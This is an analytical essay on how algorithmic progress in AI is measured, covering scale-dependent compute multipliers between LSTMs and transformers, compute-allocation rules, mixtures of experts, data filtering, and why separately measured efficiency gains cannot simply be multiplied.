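The exponent 0.28 is $1 - 0.067/0.093$, and it would be zero if the slopes were equal. The multiplier grows about sevenfold with each thousandfold increase in compute, from about 7 at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 49 at 10¹⁹ and 340 at 10²², although neither method changes.

Gwern had guessed that recurrent networks would probably have worked too, while Kokotajlo suspected that their scaling had broken. In these experiments, the LSTM's loss kept falling, but more slowly than the transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a study of speech models that found steeper curves for transformers than for LSTMs, and other work that found slopes hardly change between architectures. A new design may therefore not have a steeper curve.

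### Five orders of magnitude beyond the data

The largest of these runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues put the compute of a notable model in 2023 at 1.3 × 10²². Applying the fit to such a model means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude from data that cover little more than one. The models were also very weak. At a loss of 5.3, where the team compared individual improvements, a model typically gives the correct next fragment of text a probability of about 0.5%. Using the figure of 340 assumes that slopes measured on such models also hold for models that write fluent prose.

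On that assumption, the team reconstructed the progress made from 2012 to 2023. They arrived at a total multiplier of 3,360 over the LSTM at 2023 compute, which is the product of three factors:

- 352 for the change from LSTMs to transformers, with an older rule for dividing the compute budget;
- 3.7 for a better rule for dividing the budget;
- 2.6 for all the improvements whose multipliers they treated as constant, after allowing for overlap.

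The multipliers of 352 and 3.7 depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that comes from extending the trend of Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text and many small innovations could explain the gap, as could an error in their slopes. Larger numbers from an earlier version of their paper are still in circulation, such as the total of 21,400 in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026.

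A small error in the slopes would change the total a lot, because the two exponents differ by only 0.026. If that gap is really 25% wider or narrower, and the curves still pass through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be between 485 and 35,860. A 25% change is 0.0065, and the exponents in the comparable transformer study varied by about twice that. Some of that variation would cancel here, because both families were trained on the same data.

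The statistical error of the fits is at most 0.001, so the bigger risk is the LSTM recipe. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but hardly any time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues used a single layer because a second made results worse at every size they tried, and they trained their LSTM on stretches of only 32 tokens (fragments of text) at a time. Someone who tuned LSTMs at 10²⁰ FLOP might find a steeper curve. The evidence that the multiplier grows is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular value at 10²² FLOP.

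Even the improvements that the team treated as constant multipliers may not be constant. The exponents of the Retro and Modern Transformers, 0.089 and 0.093, differ only slightly, but by more than the error of the fits. Taken literally, the fitted curves imply that the four later improvements together are a multiplier of about 1.1 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and about 2 at 2023 compute.

### A better split of the same budget

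The factor of 3.7 came from dividing compute differently between network size and text, while using the same kind of network. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large network on a little text or a smaller one on more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger network. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, recommended increasing network size and text in about equal proportion. Later work that Gundlach and colleagues cite traced Kaplan's result to small models, to leaving some parameters out of the count, and to a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

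For a budget of 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a network of about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens of text. The Chinchilla rule gives about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues took Hoffmann's loss formula as the truth, calculated the loss under Kaplan's rule, and asked how little compute the Chinchilla rule would need to reach the same loss. Their formula gives these multipliers:

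| Training compute | Multiplier of the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

The rules happen to agree at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, near the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, so an experiment there would have found no gain from switching rules. Above that, the multiplier grows because following Kaplan's rule wastes a larger share of the compute as budgets increase.

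The multipliers of 3.4 and 18 are calculated, and Gundlach and colleagues note that nobody knows which rule many developers followed. The multipliers also depend on the reference method, which here is a transformer trained by Kaplan's rule. If the reference method is instead "a transformer, trained as well as possible", the Chinchilla rule only corrects a mistake, and its multiplier is 1 at every size.

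### Mixtures of experts

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments with mixtures of experts and took a constant multiplier of 2 from earlier studies. Forethought argues that the multiplier is larger than 2 and grows with scale, and the studies it relies on suggest this.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense networks, which use all their parameters for every token, widens as models and compute budgets grow. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted a formula for this advantage to more than 300 trained models. The team then tested the formula by training a mixture with 17.5 billion parameters, which matched a dense model that would have taken over seven times as much compute.

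The studies disagree about the size of the gain. Forethought reads a multiplier of about 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP from Krajewski and colleagues, and about 7 at 10²² FLOP from *Towards Greater Leverage*. If both multipliers grow with compute, the one at 10²⁰ should not be three times the one at 10²². A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), describes conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law and leaves the exponent unchanged, so the multiplier would stay the same at every model size.

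Replacing the 2 in the historical reconstruction with 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to roughly 12,000, closing most of the gap to 22,000. Nearly all of the reconstructed gain would then depend on scale.

At the other end of the range, mixtures of experts can be worse than dense networks. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) trained both kinds with 10 and 20 million active parameters, meaning the parameters used for any one token. With the amount of text the Chinchilla rule recommends, every mixture did worse than the dense networks. The mixtures did better when the 10-million models got 20 times as much text and the 20-million models got five times as much. By the usual approximation, those longer runs each took about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the shorter runs took between 10¹⁶ and 5 × 10¹⁶.

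That crossing is close to the range of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. A researcher with the same budget could have tested mixtures of experts, measured a multiplier below 1 and dropped the idea. Gundlach and colleagues warn more generally that some algorithms might look harmful in small experiments but help a great deal at scale.

### Gains that shrink

Multipliers can also fall. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted improvements into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large runs, and "compute-independent" ones, which help about equally at all sizes. They tested several in small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and calculated the multiplier by dividing the number of steps the baseline took by the number the changed model needed to reach the same loss.

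| Change | Their label | Multiplier at 50 million parameters | At 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token looks back at only some earlier ones) | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (a way to save memory) | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two together, with FlashAttention | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

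The "dependent" changes helped more at the larger size, as Sanderson and colleagues had predicted. But the "independent" changes lost much of their value, falling from 3.48 to 1.80, although the paper says they helped to a "slightly lesser extent". That fall is hard to reconcile with the paper's own definition, under which a compute-independent change should help about equally at both sizes.

The experiment is weak evidence either way. It covers only two model sizes, about a factor of two apart, and trains for 50,000 steps, far fewer than the roughly 600,000 that a full-size model needs. It is also unclear why the paper reports multipliers of 0.96 and 0.93 for the two "dependent" changes in the larger model. Both changes reached a lower loss than the baseline, so by the study's own method their multipliers should have been at least 1.

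Data filtering provides better evidence of a gain that shrinks. Developers usually discard most of the text they collect from the web and train on what seems best. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The RefinedWeb filter kept 13% of the text, and the strictest filter kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, often passing over the same text many times, and recorded the lowest loss for each amount of compute.

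The unfiltered sample was the worst choice with little compute, but with enough compute it was the best for models of 330 million parameters and above. A filtered collection contains less to learn, and a large model eventually exhausts it. Large models could also learn from text that looks useless. A 330-million-parameter model ended up better when Mohri and colleagues added documents with the words in random order. The multiplier for filtering therefore starts above 1 and falls as compute grows, and training on filtered data eventually reaches a floor in loss that training on unfiltered data can go below.

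*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found a similar reversal in models trained on images with captions. At 32 million training examples, keeping only the top 10–20% of the data worked best and keeping the top 40% worked worst. At 640 million, the order reversed.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) were more favourable to filtering in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They found that, with a suitable training recipe, up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset beat a single pass over a dataset ten times larger, across several orders of magnitude of compute. They concluded that filtering will remain important as models grow.

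The two results are compatible if unfiltered text takes more passes to overtake filtered text in larger collections. Mohri and colleagues found that, for a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text beat RefinedWeb's filtered version after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, about three passes over 2 billion and about ten over 10 billion. Ten passes over the largest sample is as much training as 77 passes over the 13% of it that RefinedWeb keeps, which is far more repetition than Fang and colleagues tested.

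Mohri and colleagues projected that the crossing for a full 240-trillion-token archive would come near 10³⁰ FLOP. They put the largest pretraining runs today at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2,000 times smaller, and expect filtering to keep helping while compute is scarce. Their projection extends a trend from samples 24,000 times smaller than the full archive, but their result still shows that a filter's measured multiplier depends on the amount of text available as well as the size of the run.

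### The same models, growing and standing still

Suppose a laboratory trains the same kind of model every year, a Modern Transformer with a mixture of experts, and increases only the compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how fast the model's multiplier would appear to grow if training compute followed the historical trend of 4.1-fold a year. The multiplier would appear to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but would stay at 2 when measured against dense transformers, assuming that the multiplier for mixtures of experts is constant.

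With the LSTM as the reference, effective compute grows about 6.7-fold a year (4.1 × 1.63). The usual accounting would count the extra factor of 1.63 as software progress, even though this laboratory's software hasn't changed. With the dense transformer as the reference, effective compute grows 4.1-fold a year, all of it from physical compute.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that if a method's gain grows with the size of the run, measured progress relative to an old baseline can stay fast even if the methods in use don't change. This may also help explain why earlier estimates found such a steady pace. In the model of Ho and colleagues, the multiplier depends only on the date. Runs were getting larger every month, so a gain that grew with run size would appear in that model as a gain that grew over time.

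### How much more, or how much less?

When slopes differ, the multiplier also depends on which method's run we start from, and $f(C)$ starts from an LSTM run. If we start instead from a Modern Transformer run of size $C$ and ask how many times more compute the LSTM would need to match it, the fitted curves give

$$m(C) \approx 9.4\times10^{-6}\;C^{\,0.39}.$$

The exponent is now $0.093/0.067 - 1$.

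| Size of the starting run | Transformer needs this many times less than an LSTM of that size | LSTM needs this many times more than a transformer of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 7 | 15 |
| 10¹⁷ | 14 | 37 |
| 10¹⁹ | 49 | 220 |
| 10²² | 340 | 3,300 |

Both columns measure the horizontal distance between the same two curves, but at different levels of performance. A transformer trained with 10²² FLOP performs much better than an LSTM trained with the same amount. The curves are further apart at the transformer's level, and because the LSTM's curve is flatter, an LSTM needs about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that transformer. A transformer needs only about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match that LSTM.

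A developer who wants to reproduce an old model with less compute needs the middle column. The right-hand column gives effective compute, so multiplying a transformer run of 10²² FLOP by 340 would understate its effective compute tenfold. If the fits of Gundlach and colleagues are right, the gap between the two columns grows with scale.

The published total of 3,360 seems to use the larger figure. For the Retro Transformer at 2023 compute, the fitted curves give about 230 in one direction and 1,400 in the other, and the paper's factors of 352 and 3.7 multiply to about 1,300. The total is therefore probably best read as how much more compute the LSTM would need, although the paper's formal definition of $f(C)$ starts from the LSTM's run. The direction also affects rates of progress. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the multiplier over the LSTM grows by 48% a year in one direction and 73%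 in the other, compared with the published 63%.

### Idea or scale

When an idea is worth more in a larger run, and a larger run is worth more with the idea, neither has a fixed share of the gain. The fitted curves give these excess losses:

| | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Modern Transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

Going from the top left to the bottom right cuts the excess loss by a factor of 4.3. If the laboratory adopts the transformer first and then scales up, the transformer cuts the excess loss by 17%, which is 12% of the total progress on a logarithmic scale. If the laboratory scales up first, switching to the transformer cuts the excess loss by 42%, which is 37% of the progress. Both orders have the same start and end, so neither 12% nor 37% is the true contribution of the transformer, and averaging them would be a convention.

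*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* has a more extreme example in an appendix:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T)\times T,$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Say both are 10, so capability is 100. Raising $A$ to 100 achieves nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Raising $T$ to 100 lifts capability to 1,000, and raising both lifts it to 10,000. Better algorithms are worthless or worth a factor of ten, depending on whether the compute is there.

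On the fitted curves, a laboratory with only LSTMs, but with compute growing 4.1-fold a year, would match a transformer run of 10¹⁶ FLOP about 1.9 years later and a run of 10²² FLOP about 5.7 years later. It would eventually match each transformer run, as the counterfactual reading of the scaling claim requires, but it would fall further behind every year. A laboratory with transformers but a fixed budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP would stay at a multiplier of 7 or 15.

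Scale also affects which ideas people find. Forethought argues that larger experiments make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice, because the gain grows until it stands out even against a well-tuned baseline. If nobody had invented the transformer yet, even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. This fits the results in *Slicing and Dicing*, where mixtures of experts lost to dense networks in the smallest runs.

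It is less clear whether the same is true of reinforcement learning. Forethought expects its value to grow with scale. A model has to get some answers right before there is anything to reward, and small models' performance seems to level off much lower than that of large ones. But Forethought acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence, and nobody has published a multiplier function for reinforcement learning like the one for LSTMs and transformers.

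*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that growing budgets may also explain why so many past gains depended on scale. A laboratory that expects ten times the compute next year has more reason to look for methods that work well in large runs than to perfect small ones. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. We can't estimate how much they would find from the multipliers of 2012 to 2023, because compute grew throughout those years.

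## Does one multiplier hold for all tasks, and can multipliers be multiplied?

The multiplier between the same two models can change with the test used to compare them, even when the size of the training run doesn't. Davidson and colleagues collected many examples in a 2023 survey that converted the gain from each technique into extra training compute. The models are several generations old and their scores are outdated, but the differences between tasks are striking.

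| Technique | Largest multiplier | Smallest multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction training | over 3,900 for following instructions | none on many language tests |
| Training on cleaned scientific text, plus majority voting | over 2,000 on two hard tests | over 6 on two easier ones |
| Access to tools such as a calculator and a search engine | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 1 on translation |
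| Looking up similar passages in a database | 43 on one text collection | almost none on another |
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on a set of language tasks | about 2 on two question-answering tests |

In the third row, the model had a translation system among its tools and still translated no better.

### Where 3,900 and 2,000 came from

Most of these figures are lower bounds because they come from small improved models that beat larger unimproved ones. When several pairs of models qualified, Davidson and colleagues kept the highest ratio. This is reasonable because the highest valid lower bound is the closest to the truth. However, noise in the scores then pushes the result upwards.

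A measured multiplier can't exceed the ratio of training compute between the largest and smallest models tested. In the instruction-training experiments, the largest GPT-3 model had about 130 times the training compute of the smallest. On three tests, one of truthfulness and two of summarising, the smallest model with instruction training beat the largest without it, so the survey lists the multiplier as "over 130". These results set no upper limit on the true multiplier.

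The figure of 3,900 is the product of two multipliers, not a direct comparison between two models. Training on human demonstrations improved people's ratings more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and adding RLHF improved them more than a 130-fold increase did. Davidson and colleagues multiplied the two, but called the result overly optimistic because RLHF trains a model to raise those same ratings.

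The figure of 2,000 isn't a lower bound of this kind either. It comes from Minerva, which Google made by training its language model PaLM further on scientific papers with the mathematical notation intact. In majority voting, the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues plotted PaLM's scores against the logarithm of compute, drew a straight line through them, and extended it until it reached Minerva's scores.

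| Test | Cleaned text alone | With majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university problems) | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8k (school word problems) | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science and mathematics) | 5 | 12 |

Difficulty separates the first two tests from the last two better than subject does. The survey's summary calls the first pair mathematics and the second science, but GSM8k, in the second pair, is also mathematics. Davidson and colleagues found some of these estimates implausibly high and attributed this to the straight line. Direct comparisons between models support more modest claims. On the two hard tests, an 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so cleaned text gave a multiplier of more than 67. On the two easier tests, a 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored slightly below the same PaLM,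 so the multiplier was less than 9.

Even the minimum of 67 may be too high. Google trained every PaLM model on the same 780 billion tokens, which was too little text for the largest one, so a better-trained reference model might have matched Minerva with less compute. Davidson and colleagues ran into this problem when they re-estimated the value of step-by-step prompting using models that were probably better trained, and got much smaller multipliers.

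### Newer evidence

A newer survey of the same breadth is hard to find, but three papers from October 2026 show that post-training still helps some tasks more than others. They report scores and success rates, not compute multipliers.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares four open models before and after post-training. On a test of using software tools over several turns, post-training cut the share of tasks that Google's Gemma 4 12B failed no matter how many attempts it made, from 53% to 26%. On a simulated online shop, that share rose from 22% to 45%. The other three models changed in the same directions. But post-training also raised the share of shopping tasks that Gemma solved reliably, from none to 14%. On the shopping tasks, post-training could therefore have a multiplier above 1 for a user who gets one answer and below 1 for a user who can check a hundred.

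In *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), six AI agents each tried to improve a base model on eight image, audio and video tests. In 25 of the 48 combinations of agent and test, the average score was below the base model's. The agent running on Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash raised the score by 2.8 points on an image test and lowered it by 2.3 on a video test. This is weaker evidence, because a bad result may only mean the agent was bad at post-training.

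The most informative of the three is *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026), which evaluated eighteen post-training runs of two small models on up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems. Independent runs from the same base model largely improved the same rarely solved problems, but the correlation across the two base models was only 0.25. So a multiplier measured by adding a technique to one model may not hold for another, even on the same problems.

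Duan also tried to predict the gains from the base model's success rate, the probability it gave to a correct solution, and a larger model's success rate. Together these explained 30% of the explainable variation for one base model and 24% for the other. If a single multiplier held, post-training would help most where a larger model does better, so the larger model's success rate should have predicted the gains much better.

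### The performance level

Researchers who settle on one test still have to choose a score to measure at. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how fast the compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet had fallen, at five levels of accuracy. Their halving times convert into yearly rates as follows:

| Accuracy | Compute halves every | Fall in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0-fold |
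| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000-fold |

The halving times differ by a factor of about ten, and the yearly multipliers by a factor of more than 80,000. Nearly all of the difference comes from the last row.

The statistical model that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted suggests why. It multiplies a term for compute by a term for data, and neither can exceed 1. For 2012 methods trained on the 1.28 million images that AlexNet used, the data term is about 0.86, so even unlimited compute would not take them past about 86% accuracy. A target of 84% is close to this ceiling, where each extra point takes much more compute, and 88% is above it. To reach 88%, a developer using 2012 methods would need about 28 times as many images and a great deal of compute. These are central estimates with wide margins of error, but they show how an old method can look nearly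 as good as a new one at 60% accuracy and far worse at 88%.

The multiplier also depends on the target performance in language models. Gundlach and colleagues found that their transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5.

Erdil and Besiroglu dealt with this by taking a single rate from the fitted model. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* describes this as averaging over performance levels, and warns that it takes a lot of data and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. The fitted halving time of about nine months is longer than all five in the table, so it isn't an average in the everyday sense.

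### Loss on different texts

Every language model has a loss, but developers usually report it per token and split text into tokens differently, so the reported losses may not be comparable. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, with a total loss of 500. If one model's tokenizer (the program that splits the text) makes 250 tokens of the passage and the other's makes 200, the losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5. The second model looks much worse but predicts the passage just as well.

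Dividing the loss by characters instead of tokens makes models comparable when they are tested on the same passage. It doesn't help when they are tested on different texts, because some texts are harder to predict. Gundlach and colleagues collected estimates of the irreducible loss for web text that range from 1.68 to 2.01. A loss of 2.50 is 0.82 above the lowest estimate and 0.49 above the highest, and a multiplier depends on this difference.

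If researchers test every model on the same text, models whose training data resembles that text have an advantage. Gundlach and colleagues used one dataset and one tokenizer, so differences in data and tokenizers didn't affect their architecture comparisons, but they couldn't measure improvements in either. They took estimates from other studies instead, with multipliers of about 1.7 for better tokenizers and up to 3 for better data, and considered both too uncertain to include in their historical total. One study they cite claims a multiplier of 10 for a new dataset, although most of the older web datasets in that study were within a factor of 3 of each other.

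### Benchmarks as targets

Training towards a test distorts its multiplier more than its score. If the reference method gains $b$ points for every tenfold increase in compute, and practice on similar questions adds $e$ points that don't carry over to other work, the multiplier grows by a factor of

$$10^{\,e/b}.$$

A ten-point gain from practice triples the multiplier when $b = 20$ and raises it a hundredfold when $b = 5$. Practice therefore inflates the multiplier most on tests where scale helps little.

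A developer doesn't have to cheat for this to happen. Davidson and colleagues noted that researchers tend to publish results on tests that favour their method, and are more likely to include a larger model for comparison when their method beats it. A whole field can do the same over several years. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts how error rates in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and how researchers adopted techniques such as dropout and batch normalisation because they worked there. It argues that these gains are evidence of better image classification in general only under conditions that need checking. If researchers choose methods by their results on one test, the multipliers measured on it will probably be too high for other tasks.

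### What "the" effective compute of a model can mean

Strictly, a model has one effective compute for each test, performance level and reference method. People who quote a single number have averaged over tests, and there are at least two ways to do this. Recall the idea that adds 10 points to a coding test and 10 to a translation test, where tenfold compute adds 20 and 5. Its multipliers are about 3 and 100. Their geometric mean, the natural average for ratios, is 18. But if we average the scores first, the idea adds 10 points where tenfold compute adds 12.5, and the multiplier is

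$$10^{\,10/12.5} \approx 6.$$

Neither method is wrong, but the first is more sensitive to tests with flat curves, and it becomes infinite if compute has no effect on even one test. Averaging the scores first avoids that, so it is the safer choice for a broad index.

Defenders of the single number can fairly reply that people use averages like this all the time. A consumer price index combines rents that rose by 8% with televisions that got cheaper. Nobody buys exactly that basket, but the index still shows whether life got more expensive. Davidson and colleagues similarly argued that their noisy estimates were informative in aggregate, even though they had little confidence in each one. If most techniques have multipliers above 5 on the tests where they help, post-training matters, whether or not the figure for any one technique is right.

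Averaging multipliers over a basket of tests works for questions about AI progress in general, provided the basket is broad and stays the same. But the average can't show whether a model is ahead on a particular task that somebody is worried about. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that extra training compute tends to help with everything, while a technique with a multiplier of 5 on one test is often useful only on that test.

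### Old engines in modern cars

Even on one test, at one performance level, the gains from separate ideas may not multiply. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns from combining several techniques on the same task, but few of the papers they used gave results for the techniques both separately and together.

Gundlach and colleagues ran the experiment on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced each modern component in turn with an older one, tried several learning rates for each version, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. The compute multiplier was 1.87 for moving the normalisation step, 1.44 for a newer way of encoding word order, and 1.17 for a newer activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer). Changing how the learning rate falls during training made a difference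 of less than 5%.

The Retro Transformer has the older version of all four components. Multiplying their separate gains predicted that the Modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, but the measured figure was 1.33. From the LSTM to the Modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

These look like two failures of multiplication but are really one. Dividing 21.7 by 3.55 gives 6.1 for the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, and dividing 7.9 by 1.33 gives 5.9, the same apart from rounding. That step multiplies correctly because it has to. If each $C$ is the compute a method needs to reach the same loss, then

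$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{Retro}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{Retro}}}{C_{\text{Modern}}} = \frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{Modern}}},$$

since the middle term cancels. Gains that researchers measure one on top of another, at the same performance, always multiply. The whole discrepancy comes from the four components that Gundlach and colleagues tested separately.

They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, which may then run far worse than the Model T did because nothing else in it fits that engine. Someone who tested every part this way would give each one credit for the whole car working. Similarly, an old component can reduce performance more in a modern network than it did alongside the old components it came with.

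This is the opposite of diminishing returns, although a product that is too large looks the same in both cases. Which way the error goes depends on whether researchers add parts to the old design or remove them from the new one. Here are two invented pairs of improvements:

| | Each added alone to the old method | Each removed alone from the new method | True multiplier of both |
|---|---|---|---|
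| Parts that need each other | 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.2 | 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.2 | 2 |
| Parts that do the same job | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 |

Gundlach and colleagues removed components, and the product of the multipliers they measured was too large, so the components mostly depended on each other. If they had added the components one at a time to the Retro Transformer, the product might well have been too small.

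The size of the discrepancy is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from the fitted scaling curves, while a footnote in the paper gives 2.7 and 5.9 for individual training runs. The separate gains also came from individual runs, so 2.7 may be the fairer comparison with the predicted 3.55. The prediction is about 30% too high compared with 2.7, but nearly three times the measured gain compared with 1.33. These results also come from very small models at a very poor loss, and interactions may be different in large ones.

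### Adding up orders of magnitude

Forecasters often add orders of magnitude, which is the same as multiplying the factors themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay about the effects of very rapid AI progress, estimates that larger runs and better training algorithms together raise effective compute more than 10-fold a year. It also cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training contributes a further factor of 3. Multiplying the two gives 30-fold a year, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude, and 810,000-fold over four years. If overlap between post-training and the other gains cut the factor of 3 to 1.5, the four-year total would be about 51,000-fold.

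The error from multiplying separately measured multipliers grows with the number of ideas. If a laboratory measures ten ideas separately at 1.5 each, their product is 58, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiment, the measured gain in orders of magnitude was 23% of the predicted gain using the fitted curves, and 78% using the individual runs. Applied to the ten ideas, these shares give a combined multiplier of 2.5 or 24. Neither share should be assumed to hold in other cases, but the range shows that separate multipliers are a poor guide to the total.

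Multiplication is less risky when the aim is an upper limit. Gundlach and colleagues multiply their measured 7.9 by borrowed estimates for mixtures of experts, data and tokenizers, and get 75.8. They use this only to argue that small-scale gains are well under 100-fold. That argument still holds if the borrowed gains overlap, but not if they reinforce each other. Some kinds of improvement may also multiply almost exactly. Patel and Han found gains from data and from models to be nearly independent (see "How much of the gain came from compute, from data and from ideas").

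The 3,900x multiplier for instruction training is the product of the gain from demonstrations and the further gain from RLHF. But the two factors apply to different levels of performance. To multiply them, we have to assume that demonstrations would still be worth 30 times the compute at the higher level that RLHF reached, and nobody measured that.

To test a stack of improvements properly, researchers first train the complete old and new recipes at several sizes, tune both equally well, and compare finished runs on tests and performance levels chosen beforehand. The ratio of compute at equal performance is the combined multiplier, so they don't need to multiply the individual ones. To measure each part's contribution, they can then add the parts one at a time and repeat this in a different order.

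Adding techniques in a single order isn't enough to measure what each one contributes, as the coding system AlphaCode shows. In results that Davidson and colleagues reproduce, its developers added six techniques one at a time to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the six additions lowered the score slightly. Those three may be useless, they may have made later additions work better, or the drops may be noise, and a single sequence can't distinguish these explanations. Testing every combination would, but four changes make 16 combinations and ten make 1,024, each of which needs training at several sizes. A laboratory with many changes to test can realistically measure their combined effect and a few orderings, which gives a reliable total but only rough estimates of each change's share.

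## How much of the gain came from compute, from data and from ideas

The causal reading of the scaling claim is that more compute produced the gains. This seems easy to check with the usual accounting. Astral Codex Ten quotes figures from Epoch AI in which effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, because each year developers have 3.6 times as much compute and use it 3.0 times as efficiently. On a logarithmic scale, the added compute accounts for 54% of the growth and software progress for 46%.

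But 3.0 is only one estimate of software progress, and others are up to twenty times larger. It also combines the gains from better network designs with those from cleaner text. Researchers found some of these improvements only because they had enough compute to test them.

### From 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year

Anson Ho's best guess of about 10-fold a year, from his 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, lies between estimates that measure different things. The lowest come from tests that hold the data fixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, volunteers train a small copy of GPT-2 on the same text and try to reach a set loss in the least time. Hans Gundlach estimated from such records, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), that algorithms improve about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same.

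Ho and colleagues' 3-fold estimate covers better data as well as better methods. It is also very uncertain. The conference version of their paper gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, which is 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used benchmark scores and estimated 6-fold, 10-fold or 20-fold, depending on the method. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI.

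| Estimate | What may improve besides the learning algorithm | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, NanoGPT speedruns | Nothing (same text, same model size) | 1.6× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Data | 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Data and some post-training | 6× to 20× |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | Data, post-training and distillation | 16× to 60× |

The estimates are higher when more factors are allowed to vary. This is consistent with learning algorithms accounting for only a small part of software progress, but the table doesn't prove it, because the estimates also cover different years and use different tests.

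### Catching up and moving ahead

The MIRI figures measure how fast developers catch up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute are enough to measure this. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure, because it depends on how far improved methods raise the best capability that a given amount of compute can reach, and hardly anyone scales up the old methods for comparison.

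To estimate catch-up, MIRI took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, it picked out the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any model before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. In the median of these lines, the compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year. In an average weighted toward the scores MIRI trusted most, it falls about 60-fold.

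The 60-fold average depends heavily on the line for an index value of 45, which falls 30,000-fold a year. Leaving out that line and keeping the author's weights for the others lowers the average to about 25-fold.

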